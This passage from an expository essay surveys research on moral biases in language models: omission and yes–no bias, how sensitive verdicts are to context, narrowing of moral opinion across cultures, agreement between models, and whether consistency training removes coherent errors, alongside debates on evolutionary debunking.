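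A tendency to answer "no" can look like omission bias, because "no" is usually how one declines to act. This problem affects the largest recent test of omission bias, *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026), which has 218 dilemmas in two versions each. In one dilemma, a driver has hit a deer, which lies in agony. In the first version, a friend who could kill the deer painlessly is waiting for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them.

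Someone who thinks the deer should die will answer yes to the first question and no to the second. Lee and colleagues count answering no to both as omission bias, because someone who does so lets the deer suffer in one version and die in the other. Across eight models, the rate of this response ranged from 6% to 55%. Larger models gave it less often than smaller ones in each of three model families, with the sharpest drop in Llama 3.1, from 49% in the smaller model to 11% in the larger.

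Since doing nothing always means answering "no", these rates combine a preference for inaction with any preference for the word "no". There was no human comparison group, so the rates can't show whether models amplify the human bias. The researchers also kept only contentious dilemmas, those on which a model playing five kinds of moral philosopher gave conflicting answers. The average rate was 30% on these dilemmas and about 17% on a random sample drawn without this filter.

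A model with a low rate of double noes can still be inconsistent. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered yes to both versions in 23% of cases, more than any other model. It would have the friend kill the deer, but would also stop a friend who was about to kill it.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated several reasons why a model might answer "no". A model that answers "no" to both "do you approve?" and "do you oppose?" may favour the word "no", the option printed second, or rejecting whatever the question proposes. Huang varied the wording and the order of the options independently, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels in some versions. The experiment covered 20 dilemmas, ten models and 1.35 million answers.

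Without extended reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a bias of 0.91 towards "no", on a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias. The word itself accounted for 0.70 of this and its position for 0.21, and the model had no clear preference for rejecting what the question proposed. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, showed almost no bias in the ordinary comparison of opposite questions, but it had a bias of 0.42 towards affirming the proposal, whichever label stood for affirming it. Extended reasoning removed most of Claude Sonnet 4.5's bias and about half of GPT-5.6-Luna's.

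The bias that Cheung found therefore varies between language models. In some it is mostly a preference for a particular word, and in at least one newer model the stronger bias is in the opposite direction. None of these patterns has an obvious source in a human bias that evolution could explain.

Despite the objection about wording, Huang's results also suggest that models have stable verdicts on many of these dilemmas. The models rated each course of action on numerical scales and, in a separate test, stated a decision in their own words, which another model then classified. Nearly all the free answers chose one course, and they agreed well with the ratings, with a typical correlation of 0.87 across dilemmas. Wording mattered most where a model rated the two courses about equally, and hardly at all where it clearly favoured one. A forced yes or no is therefore a bad way to find out a model's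 verdict in close cases.

### What chatbot training adds

Cheung's Study 4 compared three versions of Llama 3.1 to find the source of the two biases. One was trained only to predict text, another was fine-tuned as a chatbot, and the third, called Centaur, was fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. According to Dolan, the chatbot showed strong omission and yes–no biases, and the other two did not.

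If that is right, the inheritance argument fails at its third step for the models' omission bias. That step says that a model holds a belief because the text expresses it, but the pretrained version learned from the text and lacked the strong bias. Something in later training must have produced the bias or brought it out.

Centaur, which was trained to match people's choices in experiments, also lacked the strong biases. Its answers should be much less erratic than a pretrained model's, so this result weakens the objection that the pretrained model answered too erratically for any bias to show. However, the comparison covers a single family of models, and companies' methods differ.

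Human judgement may still be the source of the bias. Raters with an omission bias may prefer advice to leave things alone. They may also just prefer cautious advice from a machine, even if they would act differently themselves. Or the company may have told the raters to reward caution, in which case the bias reflects company policy. Study 4 does not distinguish between these possibilities, and an evolutionary explanation would be relevant to the first but much less so to the others.

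Maier told Dolan that people's ratings of a model's answers are not enough to detect biases like these. A rater who sees one answer at a time can find each one sensible and not notice that the model would have said the opposite if the question had been worded differently. Ratings can therefore miss an inconsistency even if no rater would defend it.

### What makes a verdict change

Two respondents can give the same verdict but differ in what would change their minds. A law-abiding person might refuse to smuggle illegal medicine for a stranger but do it for their own child. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested how such changes affect 22 models. They started with dilemmas in which someone can do good by breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang's leader to save hostages. They then added a sentence about the lives at stake, vividly described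 the victims' suffering, or replaced the victims with the agent's family.

Describing the suffering, involving the family and stressing the consequences each made nearly every model more willing to break the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 points. On average, stressing the consequences had the largest effect on models and involving the family had the smallest. The order was reversed in a survey of 132 people, where involving the family raised willingness by 12.2 points, describing the suffering by 10.5 and stressing the consequences by 8.3.

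The models seem to give relatively less weight to family than people do, and more to how many people a choice would help. A debunker of favouritism towards kin might welcome this difference, but the evidence for it is thin. People judged only 20 of the dilemmas, while the averages for models come from the full set of about 300, and the human effects differ by only 4 points. Some models also don't fit the pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, responded most to suffering and family.

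It is also unclear what would count as favouritism in a model. A model has no family, so when it recommends breaking a rule to save "your family", its answer concerns what someone else may do for theirs. A person can think that parents may put their own children first without feeling any partiality towards those children. The model's answer may express that general view about parents rather than a conviction that one's own child matters more.

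Xu, Zhu and Yan ran 50,400 trials with nine models on dilemmas whose characters differed in protected attributes, and found that every model favoured some groups over others. The open-source models leaned more strongly towards marginalised groups. If models simply copied in-group favouritism from text, we would expect them to favour privileged groups, who have written a disproportionate share of it. Fine-tuning against discrimination may have reversed that preference, or the models may have learned from the many texts that argue against such favouritism.

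The factors that change a verdict are also evidence about the concept behind it. Moral foundations theory sorts moral concerns into kinds, including care, fairness and loyalty. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* describes internal categories which suggest that models distinguish these concerns roughly as people do. But a model could draw the same distinctions and still weigh the concerns differently from people. Someone who recognised disloyal acts as reliably as anyone else but saw nothing wrong with them would have only part of the ordinary concept of disloyalty.

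Sauter and Schirmer's findings suggest that models resemble people less in these weights than in their verdicts. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the original dilemmas, the most of any model they highlight, yet its verdicts often shifted in different cases from people's. When the dilemma involved family, its shifts had a correlation of only 0.28 with theirs. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed with people on only 35% of the dilemmas, but when the dilemma described suffering, its shifts had a correlation of 0.61 with theirs. With 20 dilemmas, chance can easily produce a correlation of 0.3 or 0.4, so most of the individual correlations mean little. Still, they don't support the assumption that a model that agrees with people does so for the same reasons.

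Finding a category in a model's activity also doesn't show that the model uses it. Sauter and Schirmer tested this for sensitivity to context. They identified a pattern of activity associated with that sensitivity, and strengthening or weakening it made a model's verdicts depend more or less on context, so the pattern helps to cause the verdicts. This is evidence that models have some internal counterpart to what people respond to, but a model with this mechanism could still weigh those things quite differently from people.

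### Copied or arising afresh

A model that shares a human tendency may have learned it from human text or human raters, or the tendency may have an unrelated cause. An evolutionary explanation of the human tendency would help explain the model's only if the model learned it from humans.

Chu and colleagues argue that the blame bias may not be a simple copy, because GPT-4 showed it in response to a new crash story. But this rules out only a memorised answer. A model trained on many alarmed articles about self-driving cars could learn a general bias against them and apply it to a new crash. People also apply attitudes absorbed from their culture to new cases, which doesn't show that they formed those attitudes independently.

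Their better evidence is that GPT-4's responses differ from people's in the details. In earlier experiments, people had judged a driverless car's harmful action to be more intentional than a human driver's, which may be one reason they judge it more harshly. GPT-4 judged it less intentional in most of the scenarios, explaining that a car follows its program and has no intentions. In the new crash scenario, GPT-4 reported a stronger negative feeling about the machine's accident than about the driver's, but the human participants did not. So GPT-4 reaches a similar verdict about blame without making the judgement about intention that may help explain people's verdict.

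This is still compatible with copying. Text records people's verdicts more reliably than how they reached them, so a model could learn the verdict and connect it with other things it has learned about machines. The reasons a model gives are weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. When Takemoto asked Google's PaLM 2 why it had spared the less fit of two groups, the answer was often that fewer people would die, although the groups were the same size.

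The study of content effects found that models, like people, reason better about some subjects than others. This suggests how models might come to resemble people without copying them. Perhaps any system that learns from examples reasons better about situations like those it has met often, in which case people and models would share a pattern because they face a similar learning problem. For moral judgement, the equivalent would be a bias that appears even in a model whose training text did not contain it. Nobody could check this for omission bias or favouritism towards kin with ordinary training text, because it is full of both.

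A more practical test is to examine a model's pretrained version, which raters have not yet influenced. If the blame bias were already there, text would be its likely source, though the model might still have developed it from what the text teaches about machines and accidents. If the bias appeared only after fine-tuning, as omission bias did in Llama 3.1, the explanation would have to start with the raters or the company's instructions to them. Chu and colleagues tested only finished chatbots, so their results can't separate these possibilities. The bias was more consistent in GPT-4 than in GPT-3.5, but that comparison can't separate them either, because the two models differed in both pretraining and fine-tuning.

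## Do models narrow the range of moral opinion?

A model can match people's average moral judgement without reproducing most of their disagreement. Suppose half of a population rates an act 2 out of 10 and the other half rates it 8. A model that always answers 5 matches the average exactly, though nobody holds that view. If training pulls models towards the majority, their answers should vary less than people's do. Researchers measure this spread by how much scores vary across countries or topics, how often two models agree compared with two people, and how often a model sides with the majority.

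### Differences between countries

Mohammadi, Meijer and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Understand Morality Across Cultures?*, compared the variance in two international surveys with the variance in models' scores. Variance is the average squared distance of a set of scores from their mean, so the variance for divorce would be zero if every country judged it alike. The World Values Survey asked people in 55 countries whether 19 kinds of behaviour, such as divorce and cheating on taxes, can be justified. The Pew Research Center asked people in 39 countries about the morality of eight kinds, such as drinking alcohol.

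The researchers converted each country's average answer to a scale from −1 (never justifiable) to 1 (always justifiable). For the models, they compared the probabilities assigned to opposing statements, such as that divorce in a given country is always justifiable or that it never is. They did the same with four other pairs of phrases, such as "right" and "wrong".

| Respondents | World Values Survey: mean | Variance | Pew: mean | Variance |
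|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | −0.58 | 0.075 | −0.24 | 0.138 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.41 | 0.013 | 0.23 | 0.024 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.32 | 0.015 | 0.16 | 0.032 |
| OPT-125M | 0.10 | 0.012 | 0.25 | 0.027 |
| BLOOM | 0.47 | 0.004 | 0.25 | 0.006 |
| Qwen | 0.24 | 0.021 | 0.22 | 0.019 |

Every model rated the topics as more acceptable, on average, than people did, and its scores had less than a third of the human variance. But these models are tiny by current standards, and GPT-2 dates from 2019. The comparison is also rough, because probabilities and survey ratings have different units and the result depends on how one converts them. A model might also favour "right" over "wrong" just because "right" is the more common word.

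A better test is whether a model's scores vary most on the topics that countries disagree about most, such as sex before marriage and homosexuality. On the World Values Survey topics, the correlation between variation in a model's scores and disagreement among countries was slightly negative for all five models. On the Pew topics, it was about 0.6 for two models, but with only eight topics, that could be due to chance.

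Newer models match the survey results better. *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models* (Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues, 2025) found correlations of about 0.5 to 0.7 between those results and the ratings that GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini gave when asked directly. These models evidently contain a good deal of information about which societies accept what. However, a correlation doesn't measure spread. If a model shrank every difference between countries to a tenth of its real size, the correlation would stay the same.

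Models can also misjudge societies in a consistent direction. Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), in *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, asked GPT models how the average person in each of 48 countries would answer a questionnaire about six moral values, including care, loyalty and purity. Dolan (2026) reports in *Scientists tested AI's moral compass* that the researchers put each question to the models ten times per country and compared the resulting 103,680 answers with answers from 90,802 people, weighted to match each country's mix of ages and sexes.

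The models overestimated the moral concerns of people in Western countries such as the United States and Australia, and underestimated those of people in countries such as Nigeria, Morocco and Indonesia. The underestimate persisted when the researchers used local languages to question the models and 4,666 more people. The main survey was online, so its participants may be more educated and globally connected than other people in their countries. If so, the models' errors about each country's whole population could be larger or smaller than the study found.

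A model could make these errors without narrowing the range of opinion, for example by preserving the full range between countries but putting the wrong countries at the top. All of these studies also measure how models describe other people's views, and a model could describe the world's disagreements accurately while still giving everyone the same verdict.

### Verdicts on divided questions

In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) tested models' own verdicts on 1,618 dilemmas from the Reddit forum that Cheung and colleagues also used. They had about 32 human verdicts on each dilemma and collected the same number from each of ten models. They compared the share of human verdicts that called the behaviour acceptable with the share of each model's verdicts that did.

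The models came close to the human proportions when nearly everyone agreed. When people split about evenly, the GPT models were off by about 34 percentage points on average, the error a model would make by splitting 84 to 16 on a question that split people 50 to 50. The models ran at a temperature of 1, so low-temperature sampling can't explain the one-sidedness.

A tendency to follow the majority doesn't fully explain it either. On an evenly divided question there is hardly a majority to follow, yet the models often settled on one verdict, usually "acceptable". They may have learned that verdict from the forum as a whole, where 63% of verdicts cleared the person asking, or fine-tuning may have made them less likely to criticise.

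The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values that people and models mentioned into 60 groups. The ten most common made up 81.6% of the models' mentions but only 35.2% of people's. Autonomy alone accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of people's. Nine of the top ten values were the same for models and people, so the models mostly relied on common human reasons and neglected the rarer ones. Part of the difference may arise because there were only ten models but many forum commenters.

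Models can resemble people on average and still lack a particular suspicion that people have. In Wu and Dreher's *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* (2026), people and five models judged a physician who either kept quiet about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the physician's character across versions much as people did. But people also thought a physician who reported the fraud was more likely to want to harm a colleague than one who kept quiet, by 0.66 points on a six-point scale. The models' ratings of this motive hardly rose, and in three of the five they fell.

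The models' answers also clustered at the top of the scale. Depending on the model, 45% to 71% of responses gave the highest rating on all three questions about whether the physician acted from duty. Telling the models to answer as people of different ages and genders, or as students or non-students, made little difference.

### Agreement between models

Even if each model gives uniform answers, models from different companies might still disagree. *Agreement Is Not Alignment* (Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues, 2026) compared people's and models' verdicts on 500 short moral cases. Two leading models agreed 91.2% of the time, and two people agreed 88.1% of the time. The difference is small, but the researchers chose clearly worded cases, which may leave little room for disagreement.

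The models agreed with each other about reasons much more than people did. When respondents judged an act wrong, they chose the relevant principles from a list of ten, including harm and honesty. For each pair of respondents, the researchers measured overlap by dividing the number of principles both chose by the number at least one chose. For everyday cases, the overlap averaged 0.69 between two leading models and 0.42 between two people. It was 0.35 between a model and a person, so the models' shared reasons weren't simply the ones that people share. The reasons models give may not be what produces their verdicts.

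A larger study of agreement found a similar pattern in a non-moral task. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked 18 models to pick out the most important sentences in 120 web documents, and compared their choices with passages that readers had highlighted for their own purposes. In a typical document, where each reader or model picked 14 of 70 sentences, two readers shared about four choices, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, from rival companies, shared almost nine.

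Some overlap arises because models and readers both favour sentences in certain positions. After correcting for position and length, the researchers found that a typical pair of models agreed 2.3 times as much as two readers. The smallest models agreed only about as much as readers did, while pairs of models from 2026 agreed about three times as much as pairs from 2024. The models all received the same instructions and the readers received none, which may explain part of the gap. Models that agree about which sentences are important may also disagree about right and wrong. Still, the result makes it risky to assume that rival companies' models reach their moral verdicts independently.

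### Models that move away from the average

Kirgis (2025), in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, found that better models were further from the average person, the opposite of what we might expect if models follow the majority. He asked 21 models to rate the wrongness of acts in 116 short scenarios, and compared their ratings with those of a representative sample of Americans from a study published in 2015. In one scenario, a boy laughs at an amputee, and in another, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year.

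On average, the models judged violations of care, fairness and liberty more harshly than Americans did, and violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity less harshly. This is a liberal pattern in American politics. For almost every company, larger and more capable models were further from the human average. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI were closer to it.

American opinion may have changed since 2015, but that wouldn't explain why a company's larger models differ more than its smaller ones. Kirgis's results therefore count against the idea that models adopt the views of most Americans. The results are still compatible with narrowing, because models can have views that are similar to each other but far from the average.

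The direction of the difference has also changed. *AI Psychometrics* reports that older models put more weight on authority, loyalty and purity than politically moderate Americans did. It used a different questionnaire, so the comparison is loose, but a reversal would be hard to explain by human text alone, because older and newer models were trained on mostly the same text. Kirgis suspects fine-tuning, though he can't separate its effects from those of pretraining. He also suggests that companies train models to be honest, and that honesty often conflicts with loyalty.

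If Cofnas is right that empathy is an evolved tendency, like in-group favouritism, then models that give less weight to loyalty may only have exchanged one evolved emphasis for another, rather than filtered out a bias.

### Writers, raters or developers

The most common moral views in a model's training text may be minority views worldwide. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two moral surveys to ten American and ten Chinese models. All 20 answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. On one survey, the Chinese models leaned towards American answers about a tenth less than the American models did. The other survey showed no clear difference between the two groups. Asking in Chinese, or telling a model that it was Chinese, reduced this lean only slightly.

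Münker (2025), in *Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, asks whether AI systems represent human values or merely average them. Haslett's results suggest that models' answers are closer to American opinion than to Chinese opinion, which would be unlikely if models gave the two equal weight. This is compatible with Kirgis's finding, since a model can be more liberal than the average American and still be closer to Americans than to Chinese people.

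Haslett and colleagues suggest that models' moral answers resemble American ones partly because about half of the text on the web is in English. Chinese companies may also have trained their models on the output of American ones. Developers commonly aim to make models harmless, which fits the American answers because they put more weight on care than the Chinese answers do.

Human raters also influence models, usually through a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found that the raters don't fully determine these scores. One developer used the same human ratings to build two reward models, one from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. Among one-word answers for the greatest thing ever, the Gemma version scored forms of "Love" highest, while the Llama version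 favored forms of "Freedom". Christian and colleagues traced this kind of difference to what the models had learned in pretraining, which the raters' preferences had not erased.

Developers influence a model's opinions by choosing its training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the same small Llama model on two sets of example answers. One set, taken from real conversations with GPT-3.5, raised the model's share of neutral answers about immigration by 38 percentage points, mostly in the first tenth of training. The other, a synthetic set of instructions and answers, made the model more supportive of immigration. Later training on preferences usually changed these stances little, because the preferred and rejected answers took similar positions.

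In this experiment, the example answers mattered more than the raters' choices. Those examples came from language models, so the majority view that a new model follows may partly be the majority view among earlier models. But Bhatia's models are much smaller than commercial ones, and companies may use preference data with sharper moral contrasts.

### What dissent can reveal

Losing minority opinion matters because evolution may have distorted most people's judgement on a question without distorting everyone's. Suppose evolved tendencies lead 90% of writers to think that a distant stranger's life matters less than a neighbour's, while the other 10% have concluded through reasoning that both matter equally. The minority's writing may be the only part of the text that expresses a judgement evolution did not favour. A model that matched the proportions of opinion among these writers would express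 the minority view in about one in ten answers, while a model that always followed the majority would never express it.

Finding the size and direction of a shared error requires an independent measurement. Dissenting judgements could provide one, but only if their cause is different from the cause of the error. A minority view may still be wrong. Some people may reject a rule against cruelty because they enjoy cruelty, and evolution may explain that enjoyment too. The reasons for a minority view therefore need to be preserved along with the verdict, so that people can assess them.

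Models may be able to use moral considerations that they rarely raise unprompted. Russo and colleagues gave models sets of values drawn at random from those that people mention on each topic. This improved the match with human verdicts by 64.3% and the diversity of the models' values by 13.1%. But the method relied on human answers to identify which values to add, and users can't ask for a dissenting view they have never heard.

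Asking the same model again is a poor substitute for asking someone who disagrees. Wittgenstein imagined a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to check that its story is true. A model's repeated answers add similarly little evidence, because they share the same training. A panel of different models is better, but Russo's panel was only slightly closer to the human proportions, with an average gap of 22 points compared with 25 for the best single models.

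A formula shows why a larger panel may not help much. If the errors of any two answers have the same correlation *r*, and all are equally large on average, then averaging *n* answers reduces error as much as averaging

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent answers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten models are worth about 1.8 independent witnesses, and a thousand are worth just under two. Nobody has established the correlation for moral errors, which would require knowing the moral truth. If models' moral errors are becoming more alike, as their choices of important sentences have, adding newer models to a panel will provide even less independent evidence.

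## Can pressure for consistency remove the distortion?

True statements must be consistent with one another. If Paris is west of Prague, accurate maps and flight plans will reflect that, and someone who has the two cities the wrong way round will eventually contradict something else they believe. Different people's mistakes also tend to contradict one another. A learner that has to fit a huge number of statements at once should therefore do best by learning the truth and treating the mistakes as exceptions. If moral truths are consistent in the same way, a model trained on what people have written about right and wrong might keep the judgements that cohere and drop the ones that evolution distorted.

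Training usually applies this pressure only indirectly. When writers in the pretraining text contradict one another, a model predicts best by reproducing both sides. *Are language models rational?* (2024) points out that the training text is generally incoherent, so it is unclear why anyone should require logical coherence of a model that learned from it. But people seldom contradict themselves within a few sentences, so a model can predict a paragraph better by keeping track of what the writer has already said. In fine-tuning, raters tend to mark down answers that contradict themselves or what the raters believe to be true. Developers can also train for consistency directly. How any of this would affect a moral distortion depends on how the errors are related to one another.

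### Ten judgements about five people

Suppose five people need help. They are Ana, Ben, Cara, Dev and Eve, in order from greatest need to least. For each of the ten possible pairs, someone judges which person ought to get help first. Suppose also that the true answer is always the person in greater need.

The ten judgements are consistent if they contain no circle, such as Ana before Ben, Ben before Eve, and Eve before Ana. Each pair allows two verdicts, so there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible sets of ten. Only 120 of these, one for each way of ranking five people, contain no circle. A set of verdicts chosen at random would therefore be consistent about 12% of the time.

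If the judge gets each pair wrong independently with a probability of 20%, at least one circle appears 69% of the time. Consistency can often also be used to find the wrong verdict. If the only error is to put Eve before Ana, reversing that verdict removes every circle, whereas any other repair takes at least three changes. Of the ten possible single errors, four create no circle because they swap people who are next to each other in need. Another three create a circle that the judge could break by reversing any one of three verdicts. Still, a learner looking for the most consistent set of verdicts would correct the largest mistakes and miss mostly small ones.

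Now suppose that all ten verdicts come from one rule, which is to favour whoever lives closer to the judge. Dev lives closest, followed by Ben, Ana, Eve and Cara. This rule gets five of the ten pairs wrong, but its verdicts contain no circles, because distances form a ranking just as needs do. A consistency check would therefore detect none of the five errors. It would also miss a milder bias that counts need but adds something for nearness, since any rule that gives each person a single score ranks them consistently.

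Pressure for consistency can even add errors. Suppose the biased judge gets one more pair right and puts Cara, who lives furthest away, before Dev. This correct verdict creates circles with the biased ones. Reversing it removes all the circles, and any other repair again takes at least three changes, so a learner looking for the repair with the fewest changes would reverse the correct verdict.

Checking for coherence therefore exposes scattered errors, but not errors that all follow one rule. Averaging over many writers would cancel the scattered errors anyway. The tendencies that debunkers attack look more like rules, since favouritism follows kinship or group membership and the desire for retribution follows wrongdoing. A reader can usually tell from the description of a case whether it involves kinship, group membership or wrongdoing.

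Many writers complicate this, because "those near you" are different people for each of them. A writer in Lagos and a writer in Oslo will put different people first, and their verdicts conflict if both are claims about who matters most. A learner could treat the disagreement as noise and judge by need alone. Or it could learn that writers favour whoever is near them and use clues about where each writer lives, which would predict the text better.

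### Training on contradictory answers

Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested both kinds of error on language models trained from scratch. The main training text had 5,000 mathematics problems, each presented once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one condition, the wrong solution contained a random error, such as 6x + 15 − 4x = 2x + 11. In the other, a single false rule, such as expanding a(b + c) to ab + c instead of ab + ac, produced the wrong solution to every problem of a given type.

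The obvious test is whether a model gives the correct solution a higher probability than the wrong one. But suppose that an error can take ten forms. A model that had learned only that half of all solutions are correct would give the correct one 50% and each error 5%. It would win every comparison without preferring the truth. Krestnikov therefore counts every wrong solution that the error generator could have produced:

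share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + sum of P(wrong) over all possible errors)

Each problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one, so a model that only matched those frequencies would score 50%.

| Size of model, in parameters | Correct share against random errors | Correct share against a coherent false rule |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 18.6% | 43.5% |
| 12 million | 31.6% | 45.8% |
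| 26 million | 44.1% | 46.4% |
| 86 million | 59.0% | 48.8% |

The 86-million-parameter model modestly preferred correct solutions to ones with random errors. Comparing the correct solution with a single wrong one would have made the preference look three or four times as large. When the errors followed the coherent rule, the model had no preference. Its score was slightly below 50% because the false solutions were a little shorter on average, and shorter text gets more probability. For solutions of equal length, the score was 49.3%.

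Small models spread some of their probability over answers that never appeared in training, so their low scores against random errors don't mean that they preferred falsehood. In a related test with no false solutions, the smallest model's correct share was still 64.1%, compared with 99.7% for the largest.

One exception was a false rule that changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the later steps correct. The 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 55.6%. Krestnikov has no tested explanation for this, so it is unclear which properties let a false rule survive.

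It is also unclear why models favour correct solutions over random errors. The experiments began from the idea that training favours whatever a model can store compactly. Correct solutions follow from a few rules, whereas a model has to memorise random errors one by one. An earlier version of the paper claimed that more complicated false systems did worse against the correct one, as this idea predicts. Krestnikov has withdrawn the claim, because the effect came from comparing the correct solution with only one wrong one. When the number of false rules rose from one to two, the model's success rate in that comparison rose from 47% to 79%, but the correct share barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%.

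Whether the model can predict an error seems to matter more than how complicated the error is. In another experiment, the false answer differed from the correct one by one of ten fixed amounts, set by the last digit of a number in the problem. A model with 3.08 billion parameters gave the correct answer a share of 43.7%, compared with 56.6% when the errors were random. Krestnikov can't tell whether the model moved towards the false answers or only became less sure of the correct one. The correct answer still had a higher probability than the false one the rule picked out.

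Similarly, the favouritism of the writers in Lagos and Oslo looks like noise to a learner that ignores who is writing, but a model that can identify a writer's location can predict it. Variety among writers may therefore do less to expose a bias than the averaging argument implies.

How often the false rule appears also matters. The smallest model preferred the false solution in 72% of pairs when 60% of the solutions followed the coherent false rule, and in 90% of pairs when 80% did. These comparisons are fair because the false rule allows only one wrong answer. Correct solutions did better against random errors. Even with four wrong solutions for each correct one, the 86-million-parameter model gave the correct solution a share of 36.1%, compared with the 20% expected from matching the frequencies.

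### From algebra to morals

Krestnikov's models are far smaller than commercial ones, and he makes no claims about the larger models. Still, the finding about coherent errors seems the easier one to extend to morality. In algebra, the correct rules are definite and each correct solution follows from them. If a network trained on as many correct examples as wrong ones doesn't discard a consistent false rule even there, there is little reason to expect it to discard a consistent moral bias that most writers share.

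The preference against random errors is harder to extend, because it depends on correct answers being more predictable than wrong ones. A crude moral bias could be easier to predict than the truth. "Help your own people first" is a simpler rule than one that weighs need, promises, desert and family ties.

Moral biases have wider consequences than a false rule about brackets. Someone who puts neighbours before strangers may also think that all human lives have equal value, and the two beliefs are hard to reconcile. Perhaps a learner that had to fit both would detect the conflict. But people can adjust their other beliefs to suit a bias. Someone who favours their own group may come to think that outsiders are lazy or dishonest, which makes the favouritism look reasonable.

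A falsehood can survive pressure for consistency if the related facts change with it. Krestnikov replaced names in Wikipedia paragraphs according to a fixed scheme, so that France always became Japan and Paris always became Tokyo, and trained models on an even mix of true and altered paragraphs. The models did not prefer the true versions. Facts about Paris have many connections to facts about France, but the scheme changed both together, so the altered paragraphs remained consistent with each other.

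### Rewarding good moral arguments

Developers could instead try to improve a model's moral reasoning by training it to argue well. In *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026), De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet of Google DeepMind trained a small Gemma model this way, with the model as its own judge. A larger model extracted dilemmas from classic novels such as *Les Misérables*, and a logic program kept the 156 in which someone could fulfil either of two duties but not both.

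For each dilemma, the model wrote eight arguments from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or Kant's ethics. It compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. If its preference changed with the order, the pair counted as a tie. The researchers then tested the model's moral judgement on material it had not trained on.

| What the model did | Before training | After training |
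|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict when two options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Sided with the narrator, whichever party was narrating | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the user's framing of the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Chose the right moral for a fable, out of five | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The trained model's verdicts were steadier but no better on the other measures. It also used "must" and "should" much more and gave less space to concessions. De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will do so in the easiest way, by accepting whatever premises the user supplies. They conclude that developers can make a model more consistent under reordering without improving its moral judgement.

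However, a model that sides with whoever narrates a quarrel contradicts itself just as much as one that changes its verdict with the order of the options. Training removed over half of the inconsistency due to option order, but almost none of the inconsistency due to who narrates. The study therefore shows that improving one kind of consistency doesn't necessarily improve another. It doesn't show what would happen to a model that had to be consistent everywhere. The improvement also didn't extend to the model's own work as a judge. When it compared arguments written by people, its preference depended on their order 38.5% of the time after training, up from 29.9%.

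Putting four well-chosen examples in the prompt, without any training, improved both kinds of consistency more. The untrained model then changed its verdict when the order changed only 2.1% of the time, and sided with the narrator 26.8% of the time. But it accepted the user's framing in 29.0% of cases, so a model can be consistent and still reason from a false account of the facts.

The fall in accuracy on fables is weaker evidence about moral judgement. Accuracy fell by only about three points, and the researchers trained each version of one small model only once. The test also counts a moral as right only if it matches the one its designers recorded. A model that had lost a distortion could therefore miss the expected moral of a fable that teaches loyalty or revenge.

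Checking a model for consistency requires first judging which cases are morally alike. This is easy when people agree that a feature is irrelevant. People agree that the order of two options, or who tells the story, doesn't make an act right, so a model is inconsistent if its verdict depends on either. But the tendencies that debunkers attack depend on features that many people think do matter. Someone who helps a nearby child before a distant one in greater need is inconsistent only if distance is morally irrelevant, which is the point in dispute.

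### Contaminated tools

Street's reply to realists who trust moral reasoning raises the same difficulty. If evolution contaminated all of people's moral judgements, reflection uses contaminated judgements to assess other contaminated judgements. She accepts that reflection has changed human values a great deal, but denies that the changes have brought those values closer to a truth independent of human attitudes.

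This reply relies on most of the original judgements being wrong. Hayward (2017), in *Non-Naturalist Moral Realism and the Limits of Rational Reflection*, argues that evolution doesn't show that they are. Selection favoured altruism and cooperation among people who lived together, and if moral truth has much to do with those, some of our ancestors' moral beliefs were true. Like Enoch's defence of beliefs about survival, this argument starts from a moral assumption. Hayward thinks the assumption is legitimate because people similarly assume that the world is roughly as it looks when they explain why eyesight is reliable.

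But selection also favoured nepotism and would have worked against concern for people far away. Hayward concludes that people began with a mixture of true and false beliefs, and that reflection still can't separate the two. Trusting the beliefs that seem most obvious doesn't help, since a medieval samurai who kept only his firmest convictions might keep honour and drop altruism. The biased judge who got Cara and Dev right also had a mixture, and lost a true verdict by trying to be consistent.

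Realists have offered two main replies to debunking arguments. One is that moral reflection has become autonomous, meaning that evolved tendencies no longer control it. FitzPatrick (2017), in *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy*, points out that natural selection didn't equip anyone for quantum physics or algebraic topology. People developed those subjects by training general abilities within a culture, and they may have done the same in ethics. For instance, someone who condemns the Taliban's attempt to murder Malala Yousafzai for defending girls' education can explain that it was wrong because it was cruel and unjust. If these are good reasons, and the person believes it was wrong because they recognise them, evolution doesn't fully explain the belief. FitzPatrick argues only that the science doesn't rule out autonomous moral reflection, so a debunker needs a philosophical argument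 to do so.

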